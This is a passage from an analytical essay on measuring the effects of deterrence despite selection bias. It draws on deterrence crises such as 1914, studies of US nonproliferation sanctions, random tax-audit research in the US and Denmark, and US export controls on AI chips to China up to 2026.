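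Their low rate is weak evidence for his account, though. Lebow and Stein also excluded challengers whose intention to attack they could not establish, and a hesitant challenger that backs down leaves little proof that it meant to attack. This rule would remove many successes even if governments ignored a defender's reputation when choosing whom to challenge. Huth and Russett had already objected that studying only serious challengers biases the sample, and that requiring the defender to show resolve builds a suspected cause of success into the definition of an attempt.

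### Evidence from 1914 and 1902–1903

Fearon therefore looked for evidence of this process in individual crises. In July 1914, Austria-Hungary, backed by Germany, sent Serbia an ultimatum that it expected Serbia to reject. Serbia mobilised, credibly signalling that it would fight, but Austria-Hungary attacked anyway. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, seems to have thought Russian intervention about as likely as not and British intervention less likely. Russia's military preparations soon persuaded him that Russia would probably fight, but Germany did not back down.

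Britain's signals were harder to believe, and German leaders doubted them until Britain declared war on 4 August. Yet after a British warning reached Berlin on the night of 29 July, Bethmann twice cabled Vienna to urge restraint. The effort came too late, and he soon abandoned it. Fearon interprets this to mean that the threat Germany least expected had the best chance of working, even though Germany also found it the least credible.

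Fearon compares 1914 with a dispute in 1902–1903, when Germany used its navy to press Venezuela to pay its debts. Germany had consulted Washington beforehand and expected no resistance. The United States then concentrated its fleet in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings. Historians still disagree about whether President Theodore Roosevelt made a proper threat at all, and Fearon doubts that Roosevelt's signals credibly showed he was ready for war. Germany nevertheless accepted arbitration.

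These comparisons fit the argument, but other explanations are possible. Marc Trachtenberg attributes Bethmann's brief change of course mainly to Russia's partial mobilisation. If he is right, the more credible threat was also the more effective one. Fearon accepts the conventional view that the British warning mattered more. He calls the 1914 evidence supportive but not decisive, partly because nobody can know what an earlier British warning would have achieved, and partly because Germany may have thought that Russia's decision depended on Britain's.

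### Statistical tests

Fearon makes a prediction that does not follow from the conventional theory. Threats should fail more often when facts known before a crisis, such as an alliance, suggest that the defender will fight, and succeed more often when such facts suggest that it will not, because the challenger has already taken them into account. He tested this on Huth and Russett's 58 cases by comparing two correlations. The first uses only the 24 cases in which the threat failed and the defender had to decide whether to fight.

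| Known before the crisis | Correlation with defender fighting | Correlation with threat succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance with the protégé | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Geographic closeness to the protégé | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Trade with the protégé | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Arms supplied to the protégé | −0.20 | 0.14 |

The sign of the correlation changes as predicted for alliances, closeness and arms, but not for trade. The correlations with success are all small. With 58 cases, a correlation must be at least about 0.26, in either direction, to be statistically significant by the usual test. After adjusting for other factors, Fearon found that alliances were significantly associated with failure and arms supplies with success. The result for closeness remained uncertain. Trade was associated with success, contrary to his prediction.

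The defender's behaviour during the crisis gave clearer support. Threats succeeded more often when the defender matched the challenger's military preparations without exceeding them, and when its diplomacy was firm but flexible. The challenger could not have known either in advance, so both could still affect the challenger's decision.

Threats succeeded more often when the defender was militarily stronger, so this measure showed no reversal. The defender's threat worked in 18 of the 20 cases (90%) in which a minor power challenged a major power's protégé, and in 16 of the other 38 (42%). After 1945, threats by nuclear-armed defenders worked in 12 of 15 cases, and those by other defenders in only two of nine. Fearon also explains this pattern by selection. He argues that challengers avoid a strong defender's vital interests and probe distant ones, where they are unsure whether it will respond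 and so learn something from a threat. The defender shared a border with its protégé in only one of the 15 nuclear cases, compared with five of the nine others.

That explanation is plausible, but the older theory also predicts that stronger defenders will succeed more often. The figures for military strength therefore cannot be used to distinguish between the two theories. The test depends mainly on alliances and the other signs of interest, for which there is less evidence.

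Later researchers changed both the data and the method. Danilovic (2001), in *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, assembled a new set of crises from 1895 to 1985 and added compromise as an outcome between success and failure, which makes cases like Munich easier to classify. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, reanalyzed the 58 cases with a statistical model in which the challenger anticipates the defender's response. They estimated that an alliance made the defender more willing to fight but also made war more attractive to the challenger. An alliance is unlikely to make a given challenger keener on war, so they suggest that the second result may reflect selection, because states that challenge a protégé with an ally are those already prepared to fight that ally.

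They also considered another selection effect, that states challenge an allied protégé only when they expect its ally to stay out. They found this less convincing because allied defenders were more likely to fight, so challengers would have had to misjudge them systematically.

Most of their other results were in the expected direction. For example, nuclear weapons made defenders more willing to fight and war less attractive to challengers. The model correctly classified 93% of the outcomes, but it used 21 estimated coefficients for 58 crises, after Signorino and Tarar had dropped the variables that were not statistically significant. This close fit is therefore weak evidence that the model would predict other crises.

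Better models of the same crises may not help much. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that researchers may become good at predicting crises but still do little better than chance at predicting which ones will lead to war. If governments use what they know about each other when deciding whether to start a crisis, much of what researchers can observe will already have influenced which crises began.

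Lebow considers deterrence inherently flawed and rejects the idea that reformulating the theory will make it fit the cases better. His psychological account and Fearon's selection argument both predict that strongly motivated challengers will ignore credible threats. Fearon's argument also implies that firm defenders face fewer challenges, so researchers need to look at states that never became challengers to tell the two explanations apart.

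The 58 cases cannot show this because every one begins with a challenge, which Signorino and Tarar name as the main limit on their results. Huth and Russett reported in 1990 that they had spent two years on a study of general deterrence that followed the same states over time, with each year or month as a separate observation. Such data include periods without a challenge, so a researcher can check whether challenges are rarer against defenders that look firm. The researcher still has to work out in which of those periods a rival wanted something it was afraid to demand.

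## Nuclear nonproliferation: counting weapons programmes that never began

Research on nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, can include states that never provoked a threat or a crisis. There are only about 200 states, and researchers can record whether each one was pursuing a bomb in each year.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller took this approach in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He argues that American sanctions have failed to halt weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. In his account, the threat became credible in the late 1970s, after Congress passed laws penalising states that pursued nuclear weapons and the United States began to impose sanctions regularly.

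### Three successes in 22 cases

Miller developed the argument in a 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*. Saunders, Coe and colleagues discussed the book in *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), and Miller replied. One reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, reports that by Miller's count, sanctions against an existing programme succeeded in only three of 22 cases (14%). The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea from 2002.

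Miller attributes the low rate to a selection effect. A government that relies heavily on American trade, aid or military support will not start a programme if it expects sanctions, because it has a lot to lose. The governments that do start one mostly depend little on the United States or want a bomb badly enough to accept sanctions. Like the determined challengers in Fearon's analysis of military crises, they took the punishment into account before they began.

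Sanctions can still work if they come as a surprise. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before Congress passed the laws, so they did not expect punishment, and both backed down. Other states expect sanctions but underestimate them. In Miller's analysis, this helps explain why Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down when many countries joined the sanctions. Fuhrmann names these four countries but does not say which of them are the three successes. A fourth success would raise the rate to only 18%.

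### Predictions about programmes that nobody started

Miller's claim can be tested because he specifies which states should hold back and when. New programmes should become rare among states that depend on the United States, and only once the threat of sanctions is credible. The states that still pursue a bomb should be those that depend little on the United States or misjudged the threat. The claim would have been weakened if a dependent state had started a programme in the 1990s, knowing about the sanctions laws and expecting the United States to enforce them.

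In his doctoral dissertation, Miller (2014) reports that after Congress passed the sanctions laws, countries that depended on the United States were less likely to seek a bomb, and that deterrence largely accounts for the decline in proliferation. He measured dependence by a state's trade with the United States, the economic and military aid it received, and the American troops stationed there. He then used a statistical model to compare the years before and after 1976.

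A simple count shows a similar decline. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple afterwards. In his reply to the reviewers, Miller wrote that no country firmly aligned with the United States had started one since the late 1970s, while a number of other countries had. There are so few programmes in total that two or three more in dependent states could change the conclusion.

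An invented example shows how the comparison works.

| | Dependent states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 40 | 40 |
| Programmes begun in the 20 years before the law | 8 | 8 |
| Programmes begun in the 20 years after the law | 1 | 6 |

New programmes fell by a quarter among the other states, which had little to fear from the law, so something else was probably discouraging them. If new programmes in dependent states had also fallen by a quarter, those states would have begun six. They began one, so the law prevented an estimated five.

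This estimate assumes that without the law, new programmes would have fallen by the same proportion in both groups. That might be wrong, for instance because a state can start its first programme only once. If most of the dependent states that wanted a bomb had tried before the law, few of them would have started new programmes afterwards anyway, and the decline would look like deterrence.

### Which states belong in the denominator?

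In the example, 39 of the 40 dependent states (97.5%) started no programme after the law. Like any compliance rate, this figure would rise if the count included more states with no interest in nuclear weapons. The estimate of five prevented programmes would not change, because the added states start no programmes before or after the law.

This is why Morgan and colleagues left untested standing threats out of their sanctions dataset. They point out that, in a sense, the United States threatens every state with sanctions for exploding a nuclear device, sponsoring terrorists or violating human rights, and that most of these threats are irrelevant.

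Under their solution, a case begins when a standing law passes if the country is already breaking it, and otherwise when the country first breaks it. The data therefore omit any government that considers building a bomb but drops the idea because of the law. If a law deterred ten states and failed to deter one, it would appear in the data only as a failure.

The ideal denominator would be the states that would have started a programme without the threat, but nobody has a list of them. Researchers could count only states with the industry to build a bomb and an enemy to justify it. They could also count only states that had seriously explored the idea, but this would exclude any that the threat had deterred from exploring it.

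Old intelligence forecasts record what officials expected before the laws existed, but they don't provide a reliable list of the weapons programmes those laws prevented. In a 1957 memorandum quoted by Fuhrmann, the CIA predicted that Sweden would begin producing nuclear weapons around 1961, that West Germany would almost certainly follow if France built its own, and that Japan would probably seek a weapons programme within a decade. None of the three has nuclear weapons today, but laws passed in the 1970s can't explain why Sweden did not produce a bomb in the 1960s.

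Such forecasts were also unstable. In 1963, American intelligence analysts judged that India probably would not start a weapons programme in response to a Chinese nuclear test. After China tested a bomb the following year, they put the chances of an Indian programme at better than even. A researcher who used forecasts as the counterfactual would get very different results depending on which year's forecast they chose.

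### Other reasons not to build a bomb

*International security*, an overview of research on proliferation, lists security, status, cost, technical capability and domestic politics as the main explanations for states' nuclear choices. Several of these could explain restraint without any threat of sanctions. The table shows what some rival explanations would imply for Miller's comparison if each were the only influence.

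| Explanation | New programmes in dependent states | New programmes in other states |
|---|---|---|
| Credible threat of American sanctions | Fall sharply after 1976 | Change little |
| Treaty norms that grow stronger over time | Fall | Fall |
| Tighter limits on nuclear exports | Fall | Fall |
| Long-standing American protection | Rare before and after 1976 | Change little |
| Long-standing lack of interest among dependent states | Rare before and after 1976 | Change little |

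A long-standing lack of interest in nuclear weapons poorly explains restraint among states that depend on the United States, since South Korea and Taiwan both depended on it and both started programmes. The effect of American protection is harder to separate from that of threatened sanctions. Gartzke and Kroenig cite research by Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber which found that states under a nuclear security guarantee have less incentive to build their own weapons. Miller's measure of dependence includes American troops, so it partly measures protection.

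A guarantee that existed before 1976 cannot alone explain a change after that date. But protection both makes a bomb less necessary and gives the United States something to withdraw. Alexander Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* begins with a meeting in Seoul in mid-1977, where the American ambassador discussed how to keep South Korea from nuclear weapons work and a nuclear scientist suggested American nuclear protection as one solution. South Korea was responding to an offer if it gave up its programme in exchange for more protection, but it was deterred if it did so for fear of losing the protection it had.

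The effect of treaty norms is also difficult to separate from that of the sanctions laws, because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. Fuhrmann suggests that Miller, by comparing the years before and after 1976, may have attributed some of the treaty's influence to the laws. Adding a comparison of the years before and after 1970 would not help much, because the periods after 1970 and after 1976 overlap so heavily.

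Miller replied that in a model including both NPT membership and dependence, each significantly reduced the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons. He also pointed out that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976. This is good evidence that the treaty alone did not stop proliferation in its first years, but weaker evidence about later decades, when many more states had joined. Miller accepts that the norm may have grown stronger but gives the United States some of the credit, since it helped create the treaty and pressed others to ratify it.

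Export limits are a form of denial. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, notes that the main supplier countries formed a group to restrict nuclear exports in the mid-1970s, at about the same time as the sanctions laws. Miller doubts that this explains the pattern, because tighter export limits should have held back other states, not only American allies. The Soviet Union also belonged to the group.

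Miller's own evidence suggests, however, that supply did change. Before 1980, America's European allies exported technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, either of which can yield material for a bomb, to seven countries including Pakistan, Iraq and Taiwan. After 1980, Miller finds no clear case of a European government sponsoring such a transfer. He credits both American policy and the suppliers' group. If American pressure on suppliers kept the technology from a state that wanted a bomb, the policy worked by denying that state the means to build one rather than by deterring it from trying.

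Technical difficulty could also explain restraint in poorer states. If it were the main obstacle, states with nuclear power programmes should be more likely to seek weapons, because they already have some of the expertise. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that they are not. He argues that civilian programmes attract monitoring and make a state more vulnerable to sanctions. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, declassified assessments show that the United States detected weapons programmes sooner in states with nuclear power and was more likely to sanction those states. But a government may also choose nuclear power under international inspection because it has no interest in a bomb.

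Andrew Coe objects that Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He argues that the superpowers worked together to stop their friends from building nuclear weapons, because each knew that if it let its own friends build them, the other would do the same. If Soviet pressure increased after 1976, it would have led to fewer weapons programmes among states that did not depend on the United States. Miller's comparison would then understate the effect of the American threat.

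### Do treaties change behaviour?

Screening occurs when the actors who accept a rule tend to be those who would have complied anyway. In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments may comply with most treaties because the treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. Jana von Stein raised a related objection in 2005 about an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain currency payments. She argued that the states that accepted the rule already differed from the others, and that this explained much of their better compliance. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that accepting the rule still had an effect when they compared similar states that had and had not accepted it.

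The same objection applies to the NPT. If only states that don't want nuclear weapons join, members will rarely seek them even if the treaty changes nobody's mind. Controlling for membership in a statistical model does not solve this, because membership may just indicate what a government already wanted.

Kaplow argues in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* that screening states by the agreements they join is useful in itself. Suppose three states want weak, moderate and strict limits on nuclear activity. All three will join a weak treaty, so an observer learns little from membership. Only the state that wants strict limits will join a strict treaty, so an observer can rank the three by how far each goes in a series of increasingly demanding agreements. NPT members, for example, must agree to international inspections within 18 months,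 but took nearly ten years on average. By 1995, only 55% had a comprehensive inspection agreement in force.

Kaplow used states' memberships in this network of agreements to estimate how strongly they supported nonproliferation. Among states that pursued nuclear weapons, those whose memberships suggested stronger support were less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities. This gives another reason why imposed sanctions rarely succeed. If governments save sanctions for the states least committed to nonproliferation, they are probably punishing the ones hardest to persuade. Miller's three successes in 22 cases may therefore reflect which states governments chose to sanction, as well as how those states chose to respond.

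Dependence on the United States can also be a form of screening. The political scientist Etel Solingen has argued that a country's ties to the world economy decisively influence whether it seeks nuclear weapons. Leaders who want foreign trade and investment may see little use for a bomb, and their countries may become dependent on the United States for the same reason. Miller's comparison over time protects against this problem if such leaders were as common in dependent states before 1976 as afterwards. If they became more common at about that time, their lack of interest in a bomb could look like deterrence in the comparison.

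### Did governments believe the threat?

Miller's argument holds only if governments expected sanctions. Jayita Sarkar, a historian who reviewed the book, lists cases in which the United States made exceptions. President Carter used waivers to keep nuclear fuel flowing to India after a 1978 nonproliferation law. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help, so it overlooked Pakistan's weapons programme and gave the country military aid. Sarkar concludes that the sanctions laws did little in practice.

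Miller concedes that enforcement was uneven but argues that it became much stronger over time. Before 1964, the United States rarely threatened sanctions over nuclear weapons and had considered helping France build them. A threat can also deter some states even if it is not certain to be carried out. The exceptions still matter for his dating of the threat, because governments that watched Pakistan receive aid had reason to think that an ally could escape punishment if it was useful enough, even after 1976.

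Macdonald objects that the book's case studies of France, Taiwan, Pakistan and Iran contain less evidence about what the targeted governments believed than about American policy, so Miller often judges whether a threat was credible by whether the target complied. This risks circularity, because any threat that failed could be called not credible. Taiwan, for example, may have believed earlier American threats but continued its nuclear work because it expected to lose American support anyway, or because it hoped to keep the work secret. Miller agrees that more evidence from inside these governments would help, but says that few documents are declassified and that he could not read some of the languages. The statistical test is less exposed to this criticism because it uses a fixed date.

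Scholars also disagree about whether sanctions were the right tool once a programme existed. Coe argues that inducements failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive the benefits whether or not they stopped. Miller accepts that inducements mattered in Iran and that a stronger offer, such as a formal alliance, might have worked in Pakistan.

### Is the threat losing its force?

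Miller has since warned that sanctions are becoming less useful. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, he argues that deterrence also requires assuring a state that it can avoid sanctions by holding back.

Suppose a bomb is worth G to a state and sanctions would cost it P. It expects sanctions with probability q if it builds the bomb and r if it does not. It will hold back if

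G < (q − r)P.

With P = 100 and q = 0.8, a state that trusts the United States completely (r = 0) will give up any gain below 80. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of sanctions even if it holds back (r = 0.5), it will give up only gains below 30. The threat has lost more than half its force, although the punishment is as severe as before and just as likely to follow a violation.

Miller's examples are Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran. Iraq dismantled its programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under sanctions, and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programme for sanctions relief and informal assurances, but eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its government. In 2018, the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran despite evidence that Iran was complying with its nuclear agreement. These cases give hostile states reason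 to doubt any deal to end a programme. They are weaker evidence about friendly states deciding whether to start one, because all four countries were American adversaries.

The threat also depends on having something to withhold. Bell et al. (2023) attribute the success of American nonproliferation policy to the country's material power and to a domestic political consensus that made its commitments credible over the long term. Macdonald notes Miller's point that a weaker American commitment to allies would reduce American influence and might also encourage those allies to seek nuclear weapons for their own security.

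If more allies started to consider nuclear weapons, that would fit his theory of deterrence, but it would also fit the view that American protection had restrained them all along. An ally that doubts this protection has both less to lose from sanctions and more reason to want a bomb. A better test would be an ally that still trusts American protection but no longer expects to be punished for building its own weapons. If such allies started programmes, it would be hard to explain their earlier restraint by protection alone.

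## Tax audits: how random inspection reveals hidden violations

Miller's research on nuclear weapons relies on historians eventually learning which states had a programme. Tax researchers can't rely on evasion coming to light in the same way, because a false tax return looks like an honest one until somebody checks it. Tax research has still come closer than research on sanctions or military crises to measuring what enforcement records leave out, because tax authorities can audit people at random. In Denmark, they have also threatened randomly chosen people with audits.

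### Why better enforcement can look like worse behaviour

If the authorities accuse nobody falsely, the number of violations on record depends on two things:

recorded violations = actual violations × detection rate.

If people commit 100 violations and the authorities detect 10% of them, the authorities record 10. Suppose they then hire more inspectors, the detection rate rises to 40%, and violations fall to 50. The authorities now record 20, so anyone who uses recorded violations to measure behaviour will conclude that violations have doubled when they have actually halved.

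Better detection also deters people, so the two numbers on the right of the formula tend to move in opposite directions. The table extends the example on the assumption that violations keep falling by about 17 for every ten-percentage-point rise in detection.

| Detection rate | Actual violations | Recorded violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 117 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 |
| 60% | 17 | 10 |
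| 70% | 0 | 0 |

Ten recorded violations could mean 100 actual ones or 17, depending on the detection rate. The record is empty both when nobody inspects and when inspection deters everyone. To tell these situations apart, a researcher needs a separate estimate of either actual violations or the detection rate.

### Ordinary audits and random audits

Ordinary audits do not show what share of all returns understate the tax due, because tax officials mostly pick returns that look wrong. Suppose 10,000 people file returns and 1,000 of the returns understate the tax due. Officials audit the 200 most suspicious and find that 120 are wrong. This 60% error rate depends on how well officials pick returns as well as on how taxpayers behave, so they cannot apply it to the other 9,800 returns. If they audited the next 200 on their list, the error rate would probably fall, even though taxpayers' behaviour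 had not changed.

If the officials instead drew 200 returns at random, they would find about 20 wrong ones, or 10%, which implies about 1,000 wrong returns in the whole population. With such a small sample, the estimate could easily be as low as 700 or as high as 1,300 by chance. A larger sample would narrow the range.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has conducted random audits of this kind through its National Research Program. In these audits, agents may examine the whole return, whereas an ordinary audit targets particular items. The IRS samples some groups more heavily, such as people with high incomes, so researchers give each of those returns less weight to make the results representative.

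Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimate that ordinary in-person audits of returns for 2010–2014 brought in about $14,000 each on average, while the random audits they studied brought in $1,026 each after weighting. Assuming that every taxpayer owed as much as the ordinary audits found would overstate unpaid tax many times over.

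Random audits can also help explain a trend in ordinary audits. The share of returns the IRS chose for in-person audits fell from 0.21% for 2010 to 0.11% for 2014. If the IRS had dropped its least productive audits, the average revenue from the rest should have risen, but it stayed at about 11 times the wages paid for the auditors' time. A fall in evasion could have cancelled out the gain from better selection, but Boning and colleagues rejected that explanation because revenue from the random audits rose slightly over the same years. They conclude that the audits the IRS cut would have been about as productive as those it kept.

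### What random audits miss

Auditors can miss violations even in returns chosen at random. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* argues that the American random audits of 2006–2013 were well suited to finding simple evasion, such as unreported self-employment income or overstated deductions. The audits did not detect more sophisticated evasion, because doing so would have required additional information, resources or specialist staff. Random audits therefore understate evasion, especially among people who can afford elaborate ways to hide income. A sample of filed returns also leaves out people who never file.

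Some violations that auditors find are honest errors. This matters for deterrence because someone who misunderstands a tax rule isn't weighing the gain from breaking it against the penalty.

Even a flawless random audit would show only how many people comply, not why. A researcher can learn why only if the threat of enforcement changes.

### The Danish experiment

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment that varied the threat of an audit among a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns in Denmark. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the others. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. Because the recipients were chosen at random, they were on average as honest and as tempted to cheat as the non-recipients.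 If recipients then reported more income, the letter was the likely cause.

The results depended on whether anyone besides the taxpayer reported the income to the tax authority. Employers, for example, report the wages they pay, but a self-employed person may be the only one who reports what customers paid.

| | Income reported by a third party | Income reported only by the taxpayer |
|---|---|---|
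| Evasion found by the first-year audits | Close to zero | Substantial |
| Effect of having been audited the year before | None found | People reported more |
| Effect of a threatening letter | None found | People reported more |

The increase in self-reported income is good evidence of deterrence, because letters that stated a higher chance of an audit had a larger effect. A letter might also work as a reminder to fill in the form carefully, but that would not explain the difference.

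Overall evasion in the sample was modest because third parties reported most of the income. People evaded a lot of tax when nobody else reported their income, so the modest total does not show that Danes were honest or feared audits. Third-party reporting leaves little opportunity to cheat. It resembles denial if the authority simply corrects a false figure, and deterrence if people report honestly because they are almost certain to be caught and fined.

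There was almost no evasion left to deter in third-party-reported income, so the letters' lack of effect there is not evidence against deterrence. Combining all types of income in one estimate could have produced a small average effect and led to the conclusion that audit threats hardly matter.

The experiment measured the effect of strengthening an existing threat. People who received no letter still knew that the authority might audit them, and some may have reported honestly for that reason. The difference between the groups therefore leaves out the effect of the ordinary risk of an audit.

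### How much revenue comes later?

An audit can also change what a person reports in later years. Boning and colleagues measured this in the United States using random audits of returns for 2006–2014. They matched each audited person with someone the IRS had not selected who filed in the same year, belonged to the same sampling group and had a similar income. They compared the taxes the two groups paid for up to 14 years.

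Before the audits, the groups paid about the same. From the second year after the audits, the audited group paid roughly $300 more per person each year, and the gap did not clearly narrow.

| Average revenue per random audit | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Collected at once | $1,026 | 24% |
| Additional tax over the next 14 years, in present value | $3,258 | 76% |
| Total | $4,284 | 100% |

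The later revenue was about 3.2 times the immediate revenue, so counting only the immediate revenue leaves out about three quarters of the total these audits raised. The annual effect was about 30% of the immediate revenue, similar to estimates of 20% to 35% from other countries, including the Danish experiment. The main difference is that Boning and colleagues followed people for much longer.

This omission can make a worthwhile audit look wasteful. Ordinary in-person audits of the poorer half of taxpayers immediately brought in 96 cents for every dollar they cost. Boning and colleagues estimate that the return rises to about $5 after adding later revenue and counting only the costs that would increase if the IRS did more audits. For taxpayers in the top tenth, they estimate more than $12.

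These estimates assume that ordinary audits have the same proportional effect on later behaviour as random ones. Boning and colleagues checked this by matching people who had ordinary audits with similar people who had not, and found that later revenue was about 2.5 times the initial amount. This comparison is less reliable than one based on random audits because the IRS chose the audited people for a reason.

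The effect is also uncertain for the top 1% of incomes, where the estimates are too imprecise to rule out either a very large gain or a large loss. For the top fifth, an earlier analysis of random audits found that audited people later paid less tax. Boning and colleagues attribute this to a mismatched comparison. The earlier analysis compared people at different distances from the year of selection, and people with unusually high incomes in one year tend to earn less later. Correcting the comparison made the estimated effect positive.

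Economists call the increase in later payments specific deterrence, but fear may not be the only cause, because an audit also teaches people which deductions they may claim. Christiansen (2024), in *Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions*, studied more than 17,000 returns from a random audit programme for the self-employed, in which auditors recorded how willing to comply each person seemed. Those who had made unintentional mistakes complied better afterwards. Within five years, the additional revenue reached 340% of the tax the audits had uncovered. These people seem to have learned the rules rather than become more afraid of breaking them.

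So the $3,258 measures the later revenue that the immediate yield omits, but not how much of that revenue came from deterrence. It also excludes the extra tax people paid because they heard about someone else's audit or knew that the IRS conducts audits.

### The effect on people the IRS did not audit

That wider effect is harder to measure, since everyone faces some risk of an audit. *More Than Meets the Eye* (Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), an IRS working paper, used the random audits for 2006–2014 to estimate misreporting, and then examined whether it rose as the IRS audited people less. The audit rate for individuals fell from 1% in 2008 to under 0.6% in 2014. For people with incomes of $1 million or more, it fell from 10.8% to 2.6%, while in some other groups it stayed fairly stable.

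Researchers compared misreporting with the audit rate from earlier years, partly because taxpayers learn about enforcement with a delay. Using earlier rates also reduces reverse causation. If the IRS audits a group more because it suspects more cheating there, audits and evasion will rise together even if audits deter evasion.

Misreporting on some parts of the tax return rose as audit rates fell, especially on items auditors usually target. The effect was weaker for items the IRS checks automatically against other records. Plumley and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on audits brought in about $3 directly and another $10 to $13 by changing the general population's behaviour.

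The contrast between items fits deterrence, but a general decline in honesty would produce it too, because dishonest people would still avoid misreporting income that the IRS can easily check. Differences between groups are more informative, since a nationwide decline in honesty would not necessarily be greatest where audit rates fell most. But the IRS did not randomly choose which groups to audit less, and those groups' circumstances may have changed in other ways during those years, which included a severe recession.

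Earlier estimates of the effect on the general population ranged from two to 11 times the direct revenue, and some studies found mixed evidence of any effect. Plumley and colleagues' estimate of three to four times is therefore much less certain than Boning and colleagues' figure for the average person who had a random audit. Adding the two multiples would also be a mistake, because the general population includes some people whom the IRS had audited before.

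### Estimating violations without random audits

Many regulators don't inspect at random, and even when they do, inspectors may miss violations. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a statistical method for this problem, called detection-controlled estimation. One equation estimates the probability that someone violates a rule, based on characteristics such as income or occupation. A second estimates the probability that an inspector detects an existing violation, based on characteristics such as the inspector's experience. A violation enters the record only if someone commits it and an inspector detects it, so the method fits both equations together to the record.

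Suppose two inspectors receive files at random. The first finds violations in 30% of the files and the second in 15%. Since both have the same mix of files, the second inspector's detection rate must be half the first's, but the true violation rate is still unknown.

| If the better inspector detects | The weaker inspector detects | True violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of violations | 50% | 30% |
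| 60% of violations | 30% | 50% |
| 40% of violations | 20% | 75% |

All three rows would produce the same record. To choose between them, a researcher has to add an assumption, such as that the best inspectors find everything or that the two probabilities follow a particular mathematical form. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate may be badly wrong even if the equations fit the record well.

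Without random audits, the researcher also has to account for how officials chose whom to inspect. This requires something that affects the chance of inspection or detection but not whether people break the rule. The size of the local inspection staff is not suitable, because a higher risk of audit deters violations. In the 1970s, IRS district offices had different staffing levels, so some people faced a higher risk of an audit because of where they lived. Plumley and colleagues cite a study by Helen Tauchen, Ann Witte and Kurt Beron which found that higher local audit rates also made people more compliant. A better choice would be something that taxpayers cannot know when they file, such as which inspector will receive their return.

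## Chip export controls: what smuggling cases and Chinese progress can show

Public estimates of how many AI chips have reached China illegally start from court cases and press investigations. Researchers then have to assume how many chips those sources missed, because the estimates aren't based on random audits.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Critics cite smuggling and the quality of Chinese AI models as evidence that the restrictions fail, while supporters cite China's shortage of chips as evidence that they work. Judging either claim requires an estimate of the chips China would have had, and the models it would have built, without the restrictions.

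### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. The first two entries in the table follow BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and the third follows its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Most of the others follow *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, a guide by the news agency Reuters, published in Business Standard.

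| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them |
| October 2023 | BIS adds chips designed to fall just below the 2022 limits, and restricts sales to Middle Eastern countries and to Chinese companies abroad |
| December 2024 | BIS extends its controls on foreign-made products and revises those on chips and chipmaking equipment |
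| January–May 2025 | BIS issues a worldwide licence requirement, the AI Diffusion Rule, then announces that it will not enforce it |
| April–July 2025 | The United States restricts the H20, a chip Nvidia made to comply with earlier rules, then allows it again |
| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips, requires licences for five more countries and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule |

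The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions for H200 sales to China. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for these sales, as it still does for more powerful chips. An exporter must now certify, among other things, that the sales will not delay American customers' orders and that shipments to China will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

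The November rule closed a large gap in the earlier controls, which restricted where chips went but mostly not who used them. A Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide companies headquartered in China with more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless they go to a qualifying American-owned company.

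### Denial depends on deterring sellers

The controls deny chips to Chinese buyers and deter sellers and intermediaries who might supply them anyway. A laboratory in Shanghai goes without Nvidia's best chips because manufacturers and distributors, who would risk punishment for supplying it, refuse to do so. The laboratory itself has less to fear because selling restricted chips is legal inside China, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out in *Diversion and resale* (2026).

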